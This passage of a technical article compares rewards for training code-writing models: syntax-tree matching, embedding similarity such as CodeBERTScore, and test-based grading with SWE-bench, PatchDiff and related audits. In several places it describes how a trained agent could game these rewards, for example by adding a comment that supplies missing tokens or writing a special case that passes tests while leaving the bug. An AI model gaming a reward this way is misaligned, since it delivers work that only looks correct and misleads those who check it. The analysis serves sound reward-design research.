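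On APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests, the trained model solved 1.74% of problems at the first attempt, versus 1.30% for plain CodeT5. CodeRL, an earlier method that trains on test results, reached 1.71% with the same CodeT5 model, so the structural terms added little on APPS.

The ablations isolate the effect of the tree term. In Java-to-Python translation, 73.2% of programs compiled when the reward used the compiler signal and data flow, and 92.1% compiled when it also used the tree term. With the tree term alone, 80.1% compiled. This makes sense, since the reference programs all compile, and code with a syntax error usually loses subtrees.

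The results differ when correctness is measured. Shojaee and colleagues also trained variants on APPS, where the compiler signal includes tests, and evaluated them on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The last column below is the second rate divided by the first, assuming both describe the same programs.

| Reward used in training | Compiles | Passes all tests | Passing share of those that compile |
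|---|---|---|---|
| None (CodeT5) | 50.1% | 3.4% | 7% |
| Compiler signal | 71.2% | 16.4% | 23% |
| Compiler signal and data flow | 75.4% | 21.2% | 28% |
| Compiler signal and tree | 90.2% | 18.3% | 20% |
| All three | 96.5% | 26.1% | 27% |

Adding the tree term to the compiler signal raised the compile rate by 19 points but the pass rate by less than two. Adding data flow raised the compile rate by four points and the pass rate by almost five. Both times the tree term was added, the share of compiling programs that passed fell slightly. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the modest pass rate to "other complex factors". A simpler explanation is that the tree term taught the model to write valid code but did little to make that code correct.

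If so, it would help a current model much less. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from 2024, solves about 65% of the problems in a stricter version of MBPP before any further training, and those programs must all be valid Python. CodeT5 started from 3.4%.

### A tree reward in 2026

That Qwen figure comes from *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same tree match for a different purpose. Its system, SecCoderX, trains models to write code without security holes. A separate model judges whether each attempt contains a particular type of vulnerability. That judgment alone would be a poor reward, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Tests would catch empty programs, but Wu and colleagues consider good tests too expensive to write for their 24,000 synthetic tasks.

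Instead they compare each attempt with the code that the same model wrote for the same task *before* this training. No human commit is involved. The tree match is there to keep the model close to its earlier code, on the theory that this code mostly did its job, while the vulnerability judge pushes it towards a fix. The full reward is

$$r = f + v + \ell + v\,\ell\,(1 + a)$$

Here $f$ is 1 for correct formatting, $v$ is 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is the tree match. The length term $\ell$ is 1 if the code has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the earlier version. It is −0.5 for somewhat larger cuts and −2 for anything beyond that.

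A well-formatted, secure answer of normal length therefore gets $6 + 2a$, and an insecure one gets 2 whatever its tree looks like. Structural resemblance can't lift insecure code above secure code of normal length. It only separates answers that the judge has already approved. This is a much safer place for a tree score than PPOCoder's sum, at least if the judge is reliable. (The formula has a quirk, though. With a negative $\ell$, a higher tree match *lowers* the reward. A secure answer that cuts 40% of the lines gets $1.5 - a$.)

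Dropping the names even helps when a fix replaces a weak hash function with a strong one, because the tree stays the same and the model loses no reward for the repair.

Wu and colleagues tested the syntax-tree term by removing it. The functionality score, an average of test results and a language model's verdicts, fell by 5.55 points from 56.31, so the term did help preserve working code. But the share of secure answers rose by 1.97 points. Their main measure, which combines the two by crediting secure answers according to how well they work, also rose slightly, by 0.54 points, although they call the term a "critical anchor".

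### Recursive matching and edit distance

Subtree overlap counts only exact matches, but other ways of comparing trees are less strict. *Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses one in VeriSeek, a model that writes Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Parts of a circuit work in parallel, so two Verilog programs can be equivalent even if the same blocks appear in a different order.

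Their algorithm again ignores names and constants, and starts at the top of both trees. If the two nodes are of different types, the similarity is 0. If the types match, the algorithm pairs each child of one node with the most similar unused child of the other, in any order, and calls itself on each pair. It then adds up the results and divides by the number of children of whichever node has more. Two matching leaves score 1. The reward is ten times the similarity for code that parses, −5 for code that the parser rejects, and −10 for output that isn't code.

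Wang, Yao and colleagues trained on only about 800 circuit designs. On the benchmark VerilogEval, the share of first attempts that compiled rose from 76.3% to 85.1%, and the share that worked rose from 58.4% to 61.6%. As with PPOCoder, most of the gain was in syntax. On RTLLM 2.0, which has 50 tasks, the share that worked rose from 30.1% to 31.9%. With a variant that compared each node's children strictly in order, it was 27.5%, below the model's score before this training. These differences are small for so few tasks, but they fit the argument that a reward shouldn't penalize differences in order that have no effect.

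The pass rate also peaked early, between steps 20 and 50 of a run of about 150, and then fell. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward and the tests, because comparing code with one reference can't capture everything the specification requires.

Tree edit distance takes another approach. It is the smallest number of single-node changes (insertions, deletions and relabellings) that turn one tree into the other. A common way to convert the distance $d$ into a score is

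$$\text{similarity} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|T_1|, |T_2|)}\right)$$

where $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree, leaves included. Song, Lothritz and colleagues, in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, tested a measure of this kind across several programming languages and found a high correlation with established metrics. This is reassuring only if the established metrics are right. The company TensorZero has applied tree edit distance to real commits, and a 2026 experiment included tree features in a similarity reward.

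Deleting seven of the reference's 19 nodes gives the unchanged code, which therefore scores 1 − 7/19. The special case has 26 nodes and is seven insertions away from the reference. The rewrite has 20 nodes and is 16 changes away.

| Candidate | Shared subtrees | Recursive matching | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Special case | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Unchanged code | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
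| Rewrite | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Recursive matching is kinder to the rewrite, but the order is the same in every column.

### Which weaknesses can be repaired

Extra code is the easiest to deal with. Edit distance increases with every added node, and VeriSeek penalises additions similarly by dividing by the larger of the two child counts. CodeBLEU also penalises extra code somewhat, because its two BLEU parts divide by the candidate's length. PPOCoder kept only the two parts that divide by the reference's size, so only its drift penalty discourages padding.

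But recursive matching ignores the order of statements, so it gives a perfect score to the candidate with the developer's two lines pasted below the old `return`. Ignoring order is wrong for Python, though it is usually right for parallel circuits.

Ren and colleagues also clip their counts, so each candidate subtree can match only one reference subtree. If the developer's code has three identical `return` statements, a candidate with one of them gets credit for one. A widely copied version of the tree-matching code leaves this step out. Clipping doesn't penalize padding, so unused extra code still doesn't lower the score. It also doesn't change any of the scores for the repaired `last_n`, because its subtrees are all different.

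If the comparison includes only the subtrees that the developer's change introduced, a patch gets no credit for untouched code. There are six such subtrees in `last_n`. The near-copy matches all six, the special case matches three, and the unchanged code matches none, as it should. The rewrite also matches none, so it now scores the same as a patch that does nothing, instead of lower.

Data-flow matching helps somewhat with wrong variable names. If a candidate tests `items == 0` instead of `n == 0`, the tree match stays at 11/11 and the data-flow match drops to 4/5. But the correct rewrite and the unchanged code also score 4/5 on data flow. Neither measure detects a wrong function name. If the developer had committed the rewrite, a candidate with `min` in place of `max` would match its tree and data flow perfectly, even though `last_n([1, 2, 3], 2)` would return the whole list.

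Data flow and edit distance don't help with constants once the trees have dropped them, but the trees can keep them. The near-copy then no longer matches on the comparison or the three subtrees around it, so its score falls to 7/11. The special case now has the top score, 8/11. The unchanged code stays at 5/11, and the rewrite stays at 1/11 because its low score didn't come from missing constants.

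## Embedding similarity: CodeBERTScore and the tests of it

Text and tree matching both penalise the rewrite for looking different from the developer's fix. Embedding similarity is supposed to correct this, and current networks partly do. The best ones identify very reliably what a piece of code is for, but they are poor at detecting whether it works.

### One vector per snippet or one per token

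The simpler method gives each snippet a single vector, $u$ for the candidate and $v$ for the reference, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The whole snippet, however long, has to fit into one vector.

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of the same name for evaluating code generators. The measure compares tokens instead. It puts the task's instruction in front of each program and runs the result through CodeBERT, a network that Zhou and colleagues trained further on one programming language at a time. The network returns a vector for every token that depends on the surrounding tokens, so the `n` in a condition and the `n` in a slice get different vectors.

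The method then drops the instruction's vectors and those of brackets, commas and other punctuation, but keeps arithmetic operators. It looks up the best match in the reference $Y$ for each remaining token of the candidate $C$, and averages these matches to get the precision $P$. The recall $R$ is the same calculation in the other direction:

$$P = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_{y \in Y} \cos(c, y) \qquad R = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \max_{c \in C} \cos(c, y)$$

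Precision falls if the candidate contains things that the reference lacks, and recall falls if it leaves things out. Two formulas combine them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} \qquad F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

$F_1$ treats them equally, while $F_3$ gives recall much more weight.

Here is an example with made-up vectors in two dimensions (real ones have hundreds). The reference has two tokens and the candidate has three, and each cell gives the cosine of a pair:

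| | Candidate (1, 0) | Candidate (0.6, 0.8) | Candidate (0, −1) | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Best match | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | |

The recall is 0.9, the average of 1 and 0.8. The precision is 0.6, the average of 1, 0.8 and 0, because the third candidate token matches nothing. $F_1$ is therefore 0.72 and $F_3$ is 0.86, so the extra token lowers $F_3$ much less than $F_1$. Many networks average a snippet's token vectors into a single vector, and the cosine between the two snippets would then be 0.61.

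### The four candidates under token matching

Only a run of the actual network could give scores for `last_n`, but the words that remain after the punctuation is gone already show a good deal. The body of the developer's fix leaves eight tokens: `if`, `n`, `0`, `return`, `return`, `items`, `-` and `n`. (A real tokenizer may split the code a little differently.)

The rewrite contains all of these eight words except `if`. Both of the developer's `return`s can match its single `return`, because one token can be the best match for several others. Token matching therefore penalizes the rewrite much less than the tree match did.

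The near-copy also contains seven of the eight words, with `1` in place of `0`. But its words appear in almost the same context as the developer's, so their vectors should be almost the same too, while the rewrite's words appear in a different kind of expression. The near-copy would very probably still score higher than the rewrite. So would the special case, which contains all eight words, especially under $F_3$, which penalizes its extra condition only slightly. Even the unchanged code contains six of the eight.

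The `==` is not among the eight tokens because it is a comparison sign rather than an arithmetic operator. If the method works as described, changing `==` to `!=` or `<` to `<=` affects the score only by changing the vectors of neighbouring words.

### The evidence for CodeBERTScore

Zhou and colleagues first compared their measure with the opinions of programmers. They used CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks from the question site Stack Overflow, with outputs from five models for each of 472 tasks. Experienced developers had graded every output from 0 to 4. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of outputs that two rankings put in the same order and subtracts those they put in opposite orders:

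$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{agreeing pairs} + \text{disagreeing pairs}}$$

CodeBERTScore reached 0.517. The best older measure, chrF, which compares short runs of characters, reached 0.470, and CodeBLEU reached only 0.350. By this formula, CodeBERTScore ordered about 76% of the pairs as the developers did, and chrF ordered 73.5% that way.

The correctness evaluation used programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written for HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems averaging 7.7 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test. METEOR, in the table below, is a word-matching measure from machine translation.

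| Kendall's tau with passing the tests | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| chrF | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |

CodeBERTScore has a real lead over CodeBLEU, but it did only about as well at picking out working programs as METEOR, which just matches words. It was ahead of METEOR in two languages and slightly behind in the other two, and its own results varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between runs.

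To show the strength of CodeBERTScore, Zhou and colleagues give an example in which it matches `shutil.rmtree(folder)` with `os.rmdir(folder)`, although the two share few words. They present these as two ways to delete a folder, but `os.rmdir` deletes only an empty folder and otherwise raises an error, while `shutil.rmtree` deletes the folder and everything in it. The network has correctly learned that programmers use these functions for related purposes, but the match also shows the method's limit, because a program that needs one function may fail, or lose data, with the other.

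### The weak link to passing tests

A year later, Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, tested CodeBERTScore on ten newer models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Each model wrote programs for HumanEval and for 257 problems from MBPP, for a total of 4,210 programs. The correlation between a program's score and whether it passed the tests was 0.162, which is highly statistically significant but small, accounting for under 3% of the variance. The published figures imply that passing programs scored about 0.04 higher on average than failing ones, compared with a standard deviation of 0.13 in the scores.

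Plain edit similarity, the share of characters a programmer would not have to change to match the reference, did slightly better at 0.186. CodeBERTScore correlated strongly with edit similarity, with a tau of 0.72. Naik concludes that CodeBERTScore is a usable measure of editing effort but not a reliable proxy for correctness.

The averages for whole models make the problem easier to see. On MBPP, WizardCoder-13B solved 1.2% of the problems and had an average score of 0.752. CodeGemma-7B solved 49.4% and scored 0.749. (The very low pass rate may have more to do with output format than with programming ability, but a reward ought to notice that too.)

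Naik also renamed variables, which doesn't change what a program does. Giving the candidate's variables generic names such as `var2` lowered the average score from 0.879 to 0.847, while renaming the variables in both programs raised it to 0.904. Naik considers the measure robust because the rankings before and after renaming the candidate's variables had a tau of 0.81. That is probably fair for evaluating models, but the measure looks worse as a training reward. A tau of 0.81 means that renaming alone reversed about 9% of the pairs, and the drop of 0.03 is nearly as large as the average gap between passing and failing programs.

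These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues compared outputs only with other outputs for the same question, whereas Naik pooled all problems and all models. Some problems produce high scores whatever the model writes, perhaps because they have only one natural solution, and pooling lets those differences obscure the ranking within each problem. GRPO also compares only attempts at the same task, so in this respect Zhou and colleagues' test is closer to training.

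A similarity measure can usually rank a working program above one that solves the wrong problem, because the failing program resembles the reference less. It is almost no help when the failing program is wrong by only one operator. Even the favourable result, a tau of 0.422 on Python, means that about 29% of the pairs with one working and one failing program were ranked in the wrong order.

### Where newer embedding models stand

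CodeBERT is an old network, and its successors are much less affected by differences in wording. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, tested 14 embedding models on code that a language model had rewritten without changing its behaviour. They started from 100 short programs in each of three languages and kept 4,500 rewritten versions that each passed 100 tests. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each original and its most heavily rewritten versions. The last column is the share of searches in which the ten nearest programs in other languages included a solution to the same problem.

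| Embedding model | Loops and conditions rewritten | Helper functions rearranged | Dead code added | Finds same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder (2022) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Voyage-Code-3 (2024) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 98.5% |
| Jina-Code-1.5B (2025) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (2025) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 99% |

Rewriting control flow affected all 14 models least, which is encouraging for correct patches that use a different loop or condition. But a recent model isn't necessarily suitable. Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, also from 2025, found programs that solve the same problem only 14% of the time, though it was the best at finding other programs *by the same author*. The two abilities were strongly negatively correlated across the 14 models (−0.93). Used as a reward, a model like this would favour patches in the developer's personal style.

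In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) made edits that break a program, which Sun and colleagues had not done. They wrote descriptions of 939 Python functions and paired each description with a correct implementation and, in all but one case, four versions each with a single bug, such as a wrong comparison or two swapped arguments. They ran the code to confirm that every correct version passed its tests and every buggy one failed. Then they used 23 embedding set-ups to rank all 4,694 snippets by closeness to each description.

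The best model, Gemini Embedding 2, always ranked the correct function in its top ten, but ranked it first in only 33.1% of cases. When it was wrong, it ranked one of the four buggy versions first 99.4% of the time. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the correct function first in 21.4% of cases. Choosing at random among the correct function and its four buggy versions would give 20%. Gemini's figure rose to 67.8% when only one buggy version was left in, where random choice would give 50%, and to 99.3% when all four were removed.

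No type of bug was easy to detect. Averaged over the models, a buggy version scored at least as high as the correct one in 39% to 48% of comparisons, depending on the type of bug. Wrong comparison operators were the hardest to detect. The size of the edit made no meaningful difference.

This test matches a description with code, whereas a reward would match code with code, so an exact copy of the reference would always score highest. The test is still informative about Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which appears in both studies. The model can almost always recognise a solution to the same problem in another programming language, but it can barely distinguish a working function from one with a single bug.

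Comparisons of real code are consistent with this. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared functions that contained a security hole with their repaired versions and found cosine similarities of typically 0.97 to 0.99. For UniXcoder the median was 0.993, a distance of 0.007. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, even the *lightest* correct rewrites moved UniXcoder's vectors about 5 to 13 times as far, by an average of 0.035 to 0.095 depending on the type of rewrite. The two studies used different code, and real functions are probably longer, so a fix changes a smaller share of them. But if a similar ratio holds for a given task, code with the hole left open gets a higher reward than a correct repair that is written differently.

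The networks may still encode more information about behaviour than cosine similarity shows. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examined ways to detect whether a small edit changes what a program does. For every type of edit in Java and C, an embedding network fine-tuned for this task detected more of the edits that left behaviour unchanged than prompting a language model did. This is good evidence that embeddings can represent at least some of these details. It doesn't show that plain cosine similarity can detect them, because the success came from training on labelled examples, and someone first has to determine which edits leave behaviour unchanged.

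*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gets reliable labels in a similar way. It measures how similarly two programs behave by differential fuzzing, which runs both on many generated inputs and compares the outputs. This requires running the code, which embedding similarity was meant to avoid.

### What training would do with the score

Embedding scores fall within a narrow range. Zhou and colleagues found that even unrelated pairs of programs scored 0.78 on average in Java and 0.76 in C++. Their correction subtracts this baseline $b$ and divides by $1 - b$, which spreads the scores between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The correction has no effect on GRPO, which uses only the relative differences within a group. Differences in the third decimal place still train the model as strongly as larger differences would, whether they come from a bug, a variable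 name or no clear cause.

The narrow range is useful when the score is a small addition to a test result. Suppose four attempts have similarity scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98, and all but the first pass the tests, which adds 1 to their rewards. The failing attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 even though it resembles the reference most. Unlike PPOCoder's tree and data-flow terms, the embedding score varies too little here to outweigh a failed test. But when every attempt in the group gets the same test result, similarity alone determines the advantages. If all four pass, training discourages the correct patch that resembles the reference least.

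Comments are another way to raise the score without fixing anything. An agent could leave `last_n` as it is and add the comment `# if n is 0, return an empty list`. Under CodeBERTScore, the comment supplies the two missing words, `if` and `0`. Their vectors would differ somewhat from the vectors for the same words in real code, and the other words in the comment would lower precision somewhat, but $F_3$ gives precision little weight.

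*CreativeBench* (2026) measured how far harmless edits move the vectors of CodeXEmbed, a model that represents each piece of code as a single vector. Renaming one variable had almost no effect (a distance of 0.0008), and adding a short comment moved the vector by 0.0075. Lengthening the comments until the file grew from 184 to 801 characters moved it by 0.033, about 40% of the average distance between solutions that different models wrote for the same task. *CreativeBench* treats this as reassuringly small, but under a reward that magnifies small differences, a shift of this size would give the agent a reason to adjust its comments. It is easy to remove comments before scoring, but harder to remove every useless line of code.

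A more serious problem is that the scorer is itself a trained network. Nobody can list its weaknesses in advance, unlike those of a text or tree comparison, which anyone can work out from the formula, as in the earlier examples. The network learned from code that people wrote for ordinary reasons. Reinforcement learning tries hundreds of thousands of patches and reinforces whatever scores well, so it is likely to drift towards code unlike anything in the network's training data, where the score may mean very little. A correlation measured on Codex's outputs in 2023 is not guaranteed to hold for a model trained for a thousand steps to raise the score. Whether this drift would happen quickly with a code embedding is an open question, since hardly anyone has trained a model on one.

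### Who has used it as a reward

No published system appears to have trained a repository-level coding agent on embedding similarity alone. In the survey by Masud and colleagues, which covers work up to the end of 2025, the systems for resolving issues use tests, text similarity, search quality or learned judgements as rewards. The closest systems are PairCode and SecRepair, both from 2024, which repair security holes. Their reward compares the output with the reference patch using a combination of CodeBLEU and BERTScore, the general-language method on which CodeBERTScore is based.

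*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) compared short programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, with reference programs. It embedded each program as a single vector, using a small model for ordinary sentences, and took the cosine between the two vectors. This cosine made up half of the similarity score, and the overlap in the names that the two programs define made up the other half. The score was added to rewards for format and execution.

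*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) uses embeddings in a more limited way. It trains one model to insert bugs and another to fix them, and uses Voyage-Code-3 to keep the inserted bugs realistic. To calculate the reward, it embeds the change rather than the whole program and averages its cosine similarity with the most similar changes in a reference set. It then subtracts a running average of recent scores, because the absolute level shifts between batches and between embedding models. Unit tests still determine whether a bug is valid. This seems a sensible use of embeddings, because the aim is to produce bugs that resemble the ones people make.

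The terms in this area are easy to confuse. The similarity reward in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) is based on cosines, but its vectors are weighted counts of short token sequences and syntax-tree features, computed without a neural network. The language-model judge in *Nemotron-Cascade*, by Wang and colleagues, is also called semantic similarity.

An embedding network processes each patch separately, so the comparison can use only the information kept in their vectors. A language model processes both patches together and can work out that the rewrite, too, returns an empty list when `n` is 0. It may also get this wrong or be influenced by superficial features. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) added such features to programs without changing what the programs do, and this shifted the accuracy of all four language-model judges it tested.

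## Functional tests: what passing them shows

Functional tests avoid the main fault of similarity measures, which penalize a correct patch for looking different from the developer's. But a test checks only the inputs someone chose, and in these tasks the expected outputs usually come from the same commit as the reference patch. Tests can therefore accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, and both errors are common on the standard benchmarks.

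### The all-or-nothing reward

A typical reward based on tests is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the candidate passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Golubev and colleagues use this rule with a deduction for long attempts. The deduction starts at a set number of steps and grows to a full point at the step limit, so a correct patch that reaches the limit scores 0, the same as a quick failure.

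Partial credit for passing most of the tests can teach a model to leave the code alone. Suppose a task has one fail-to-pass test and 200 pass-to-pass tests. The unchanged code passes 200 of the 201, so in a group where no attempt fixes the bug, an attempt that changes nothing would score higher than every attempt that broke an old test. Under the all-or-nothing rule, all of these attempts get 0.

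For `last_n`, the developer's test `last_n([1, 2, 3], 0)` is the fail-to-pass test. Suppose the project already had another test, `last_n([1, 2, 3], 2)`, which expects `[2, 3]`. The old code passes it, so it is a pass-to-pass test.

| Candidate | Correct? | `n` = 0 (fail-to-pass) | `n` = 2 (pass-to-pass) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | Yes | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Special case | Only for lists of three | Pass | Pass | 1 |
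| Near-copy | No | Fail | Pass | 0 |
| Unchanged code | No | Fail | Pass | 0 |

In a GRPO group of these four candidates, the rewrite and the special case get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. The tests give the rewrite the top reward, which none of the similarity measures do. But the special case gets the same reward, although it leaves the bug in place for almost every list.

The near-copy fails only because it never fixed the original bug. Neither test uses `n` = 1, so they don't detect its second bug, which occurs at that value. If its condition were `n <= 1` instead of `n == 1`, it would pass both tests, even though a request for the last item would still return nothing. An agent could write this version by mistake, without trying to fit the test. Program repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. The rewrite,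 the special case and this `n <= 1` version are all plausible in this sense.

### Two inputs out of billions

`last_n` accepts lists of any length. Even if the lists held at most ten single digits and `n` went no higher than 10, there would be about 122 billion possible inputs, and the two tests check only two of them. A third test with a four-item list would expose the special case, but an agent could extend the condition to cover that list too. For any finite set of tests on a function like this, someone could write a program that passes them all and is wrong on every other input.

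Tests are still useful because people seldom write programs that work only on the tested inputs. If a programmer's code handles `n` = 0 correctly for a list of three items, it nearly always does so for a list of four, since nothing in the problem depends on the length. Inferring that code works on untested inputs therefore relies on an assumption about how the code was written, and the inference is weaker for code from a model rewarded in training for passing tests.

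What a test checks after running the code also matters. A test that called `last_n([1, 2, 3], 0)` and checked only that the result was a list would execute both of the developer's new lines, but all four candidates would pass it. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between running the changed code and checking what it does. They also note that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number accepted. Whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on whether the new tests check for the correct behavior.

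### Running all of the project's tests

SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the developer's pull request modified, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still pass.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran every developer test in each repository on 877 plausible patches that three agent systems (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified. They ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces, and repeated the relevant tests to screen out unstable ones. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the three systems' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

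One of these patches, from CodeStory, changed how the web framework Django encodes session data. It passed the tests in the modified files but failed another developer test, apparently because Django's existing decoding function could not read the new encoding. A reward based on the whole test suite would have caught this but taken more computing time.

### How PatchDiff looks for differences

Even the developers' full test suite checks only what they thought of. Wang, Pradel and Liu therefore built PatchDiff, which searches for differential tests, meaning inputs on which the candidate and the reference code give different outputs. The call `last_n([1, 2, 3, 4], 0)` is a differential test for the special case.

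PatchDiff first skips any candidate that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments. It then runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of function calls from each test to a function that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that isn't test code becomes a target. Developers call this function directly in their tests, so they usually have definite expectations of what it should do.

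The tool works on up to ten targets, preferring those closest to the changed code. For each one, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the relevant code and an example of how an existing test reaches the change. The model has ten tries per target to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. If a file of tests finds no difference and some of its tests fail with both patches, the model has up to two rounds to repair it.

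Finally, PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times on each version and keeps those that pass all 20 times on one version and fail at least once on the other. Wu, Feng and colleagues note that this rule requires stable results only on the passing side. The 20 repetitions therefore screen out unstable tests less reliably than they might seem to. A test that fails at random 5% of the time, whichever patch is in place, would satisfy the rule in about 46% of cases. The number of false alarms is probably still small, because such a test would first have to show a difference by chance to reach this step.

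PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches. Combining this with the developer tests gives four groups:

| | PatchDiff found a difference | PatchDiff found none |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a developer test | 45 | 23 |
| Passed all developer tests | 215 | 594 |

The 215 patches in the lower left are the tool's main contribution, since no existing test separated them from the reference. Two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences at all on the 133 patches where Wang, Pradel and Liu could try them, while PatchDiff found differences for 56. (It was an uneven contest, because Pynguin managed to produce tests for only three of those patches and CoverUp for 40.)

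The upper row gives a rough idea of how much PatchDiff misses. All 68 patches there behave differently from the reference, since a developer test passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff found a difference in only 45 of them, about two thirds, so some of the 594 patches that neither check flagged probably differ from the reference too.

### What a difference proves

A patch can produce different output from the developer's fix and still be correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 flagged patches by hand, comparing each with the issue text, the test results and the developer's fix. They judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

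Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the reported issue but broke something else. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the false report but also let through points that really had imaginary coordinates, which PatchDiff exposed with a test that created such a point. Another six patches fixed the reported problem for only some valid inputs.

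The uncertain patches mostly differ from the reference in ways that the issue doesn't specify. In one case, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save a figure object to a file. Both the candidate and the reference fix saving, but after loading, the candidate's figure has lost its link to the drawing canvas, while the reference's figure still has one. The issue doesn't specify whether a loaded figure needs this link.

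The same thing can happen to the rewrite, which differs from the reference patch only when `n` is negative, a case the bug report doesn't mention. If the language model tried `last_n([1, 2, 3], -1)`, PatchDiff would flag the rewrite for returning `[]` where the reference patch returns `[2, 3]`. A reviewer might call the rewrite uncertain, or correct on the grounds that -1 isn't a valid request. For two of the four patches judged correct, the differential test also used an input with no defined result.

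This limits differential testing as a reward. If an attempt had to agree with the reference on every generated input, the special case would rightly fail on `last_n([1, 2, 3, 4], 0)`, but the rewrite would wrongly fail on `last_n([1, 2, 3], -1)`. For the comparison to be fair, someone must first specify which inputs count. Reviewers can settle more of the differences when the intended behaviour is easier to establish. Wu, Feng and colleagues cite an older study of Java repairs in which generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches labelled "correct". Follow-up work found that ten of those labels were wrong and that the other six differences were false alarms.

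### Why the sample doesn't give an error rate

Wang, Pradel and Liu use their sample to estimate how many plausible patches are wrong. If the sample's error rate (22 out of 77) holds for all 260 flagged patches, about 74 of them are incorrect. Adding the 23 patches that failed developer tests without being flagged gives 97 incorrect patches out of 877, or about 11%. They conclude that the three systems' scores were too high by 6.4 points on average (their abstract gives 6.2).

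Wu, Feng and colleagues decline to use this estimate because it depends on the study's assumptions about sampling. The calculation treats all 594 patches that neither check flagged as correct, although the reviewers inspected none of them. It also assumes that the 183 flagged patches nobody inspected resemble the 77 that the reviewers did inspect.

How the uncertain patches are counted makes an even bigger difference. The 11% estimate in effect counts all 51 as correct, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to 31%. The true figure is presumably somewhere between, but the issue texts don't contain enough information to say where, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. The audit therefore reports the raw counts and keeps the uncertain group separate.

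Other projects have tried to fix inadequate tests by adding more. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench and checked by hand each case where a candidate patch and the reference patch gave different results. One task was to make the plotting library seaborn handle missing data when fitting a curve. The original test had missing values in both x and y. A patch by an IBM agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths, so it failed when only x had a missing value. The extra tests showed that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests, and that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong.

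In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for code that the benchmark's original tests did not reach. They also wrote deliberately wrong but believable patches to find out which ones would pass. The strengthened tests, which covered half of the benchmark, rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

That is a much larger correction than the one from PatchDiff, but the two are hard to compare because stronger tests can also be wrong. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues, the SWE-ABS team checked its new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that were tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch and so could reject a valid alternative. The team corrected or removed these tests before reporting its results.

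### Tests that reject correct code

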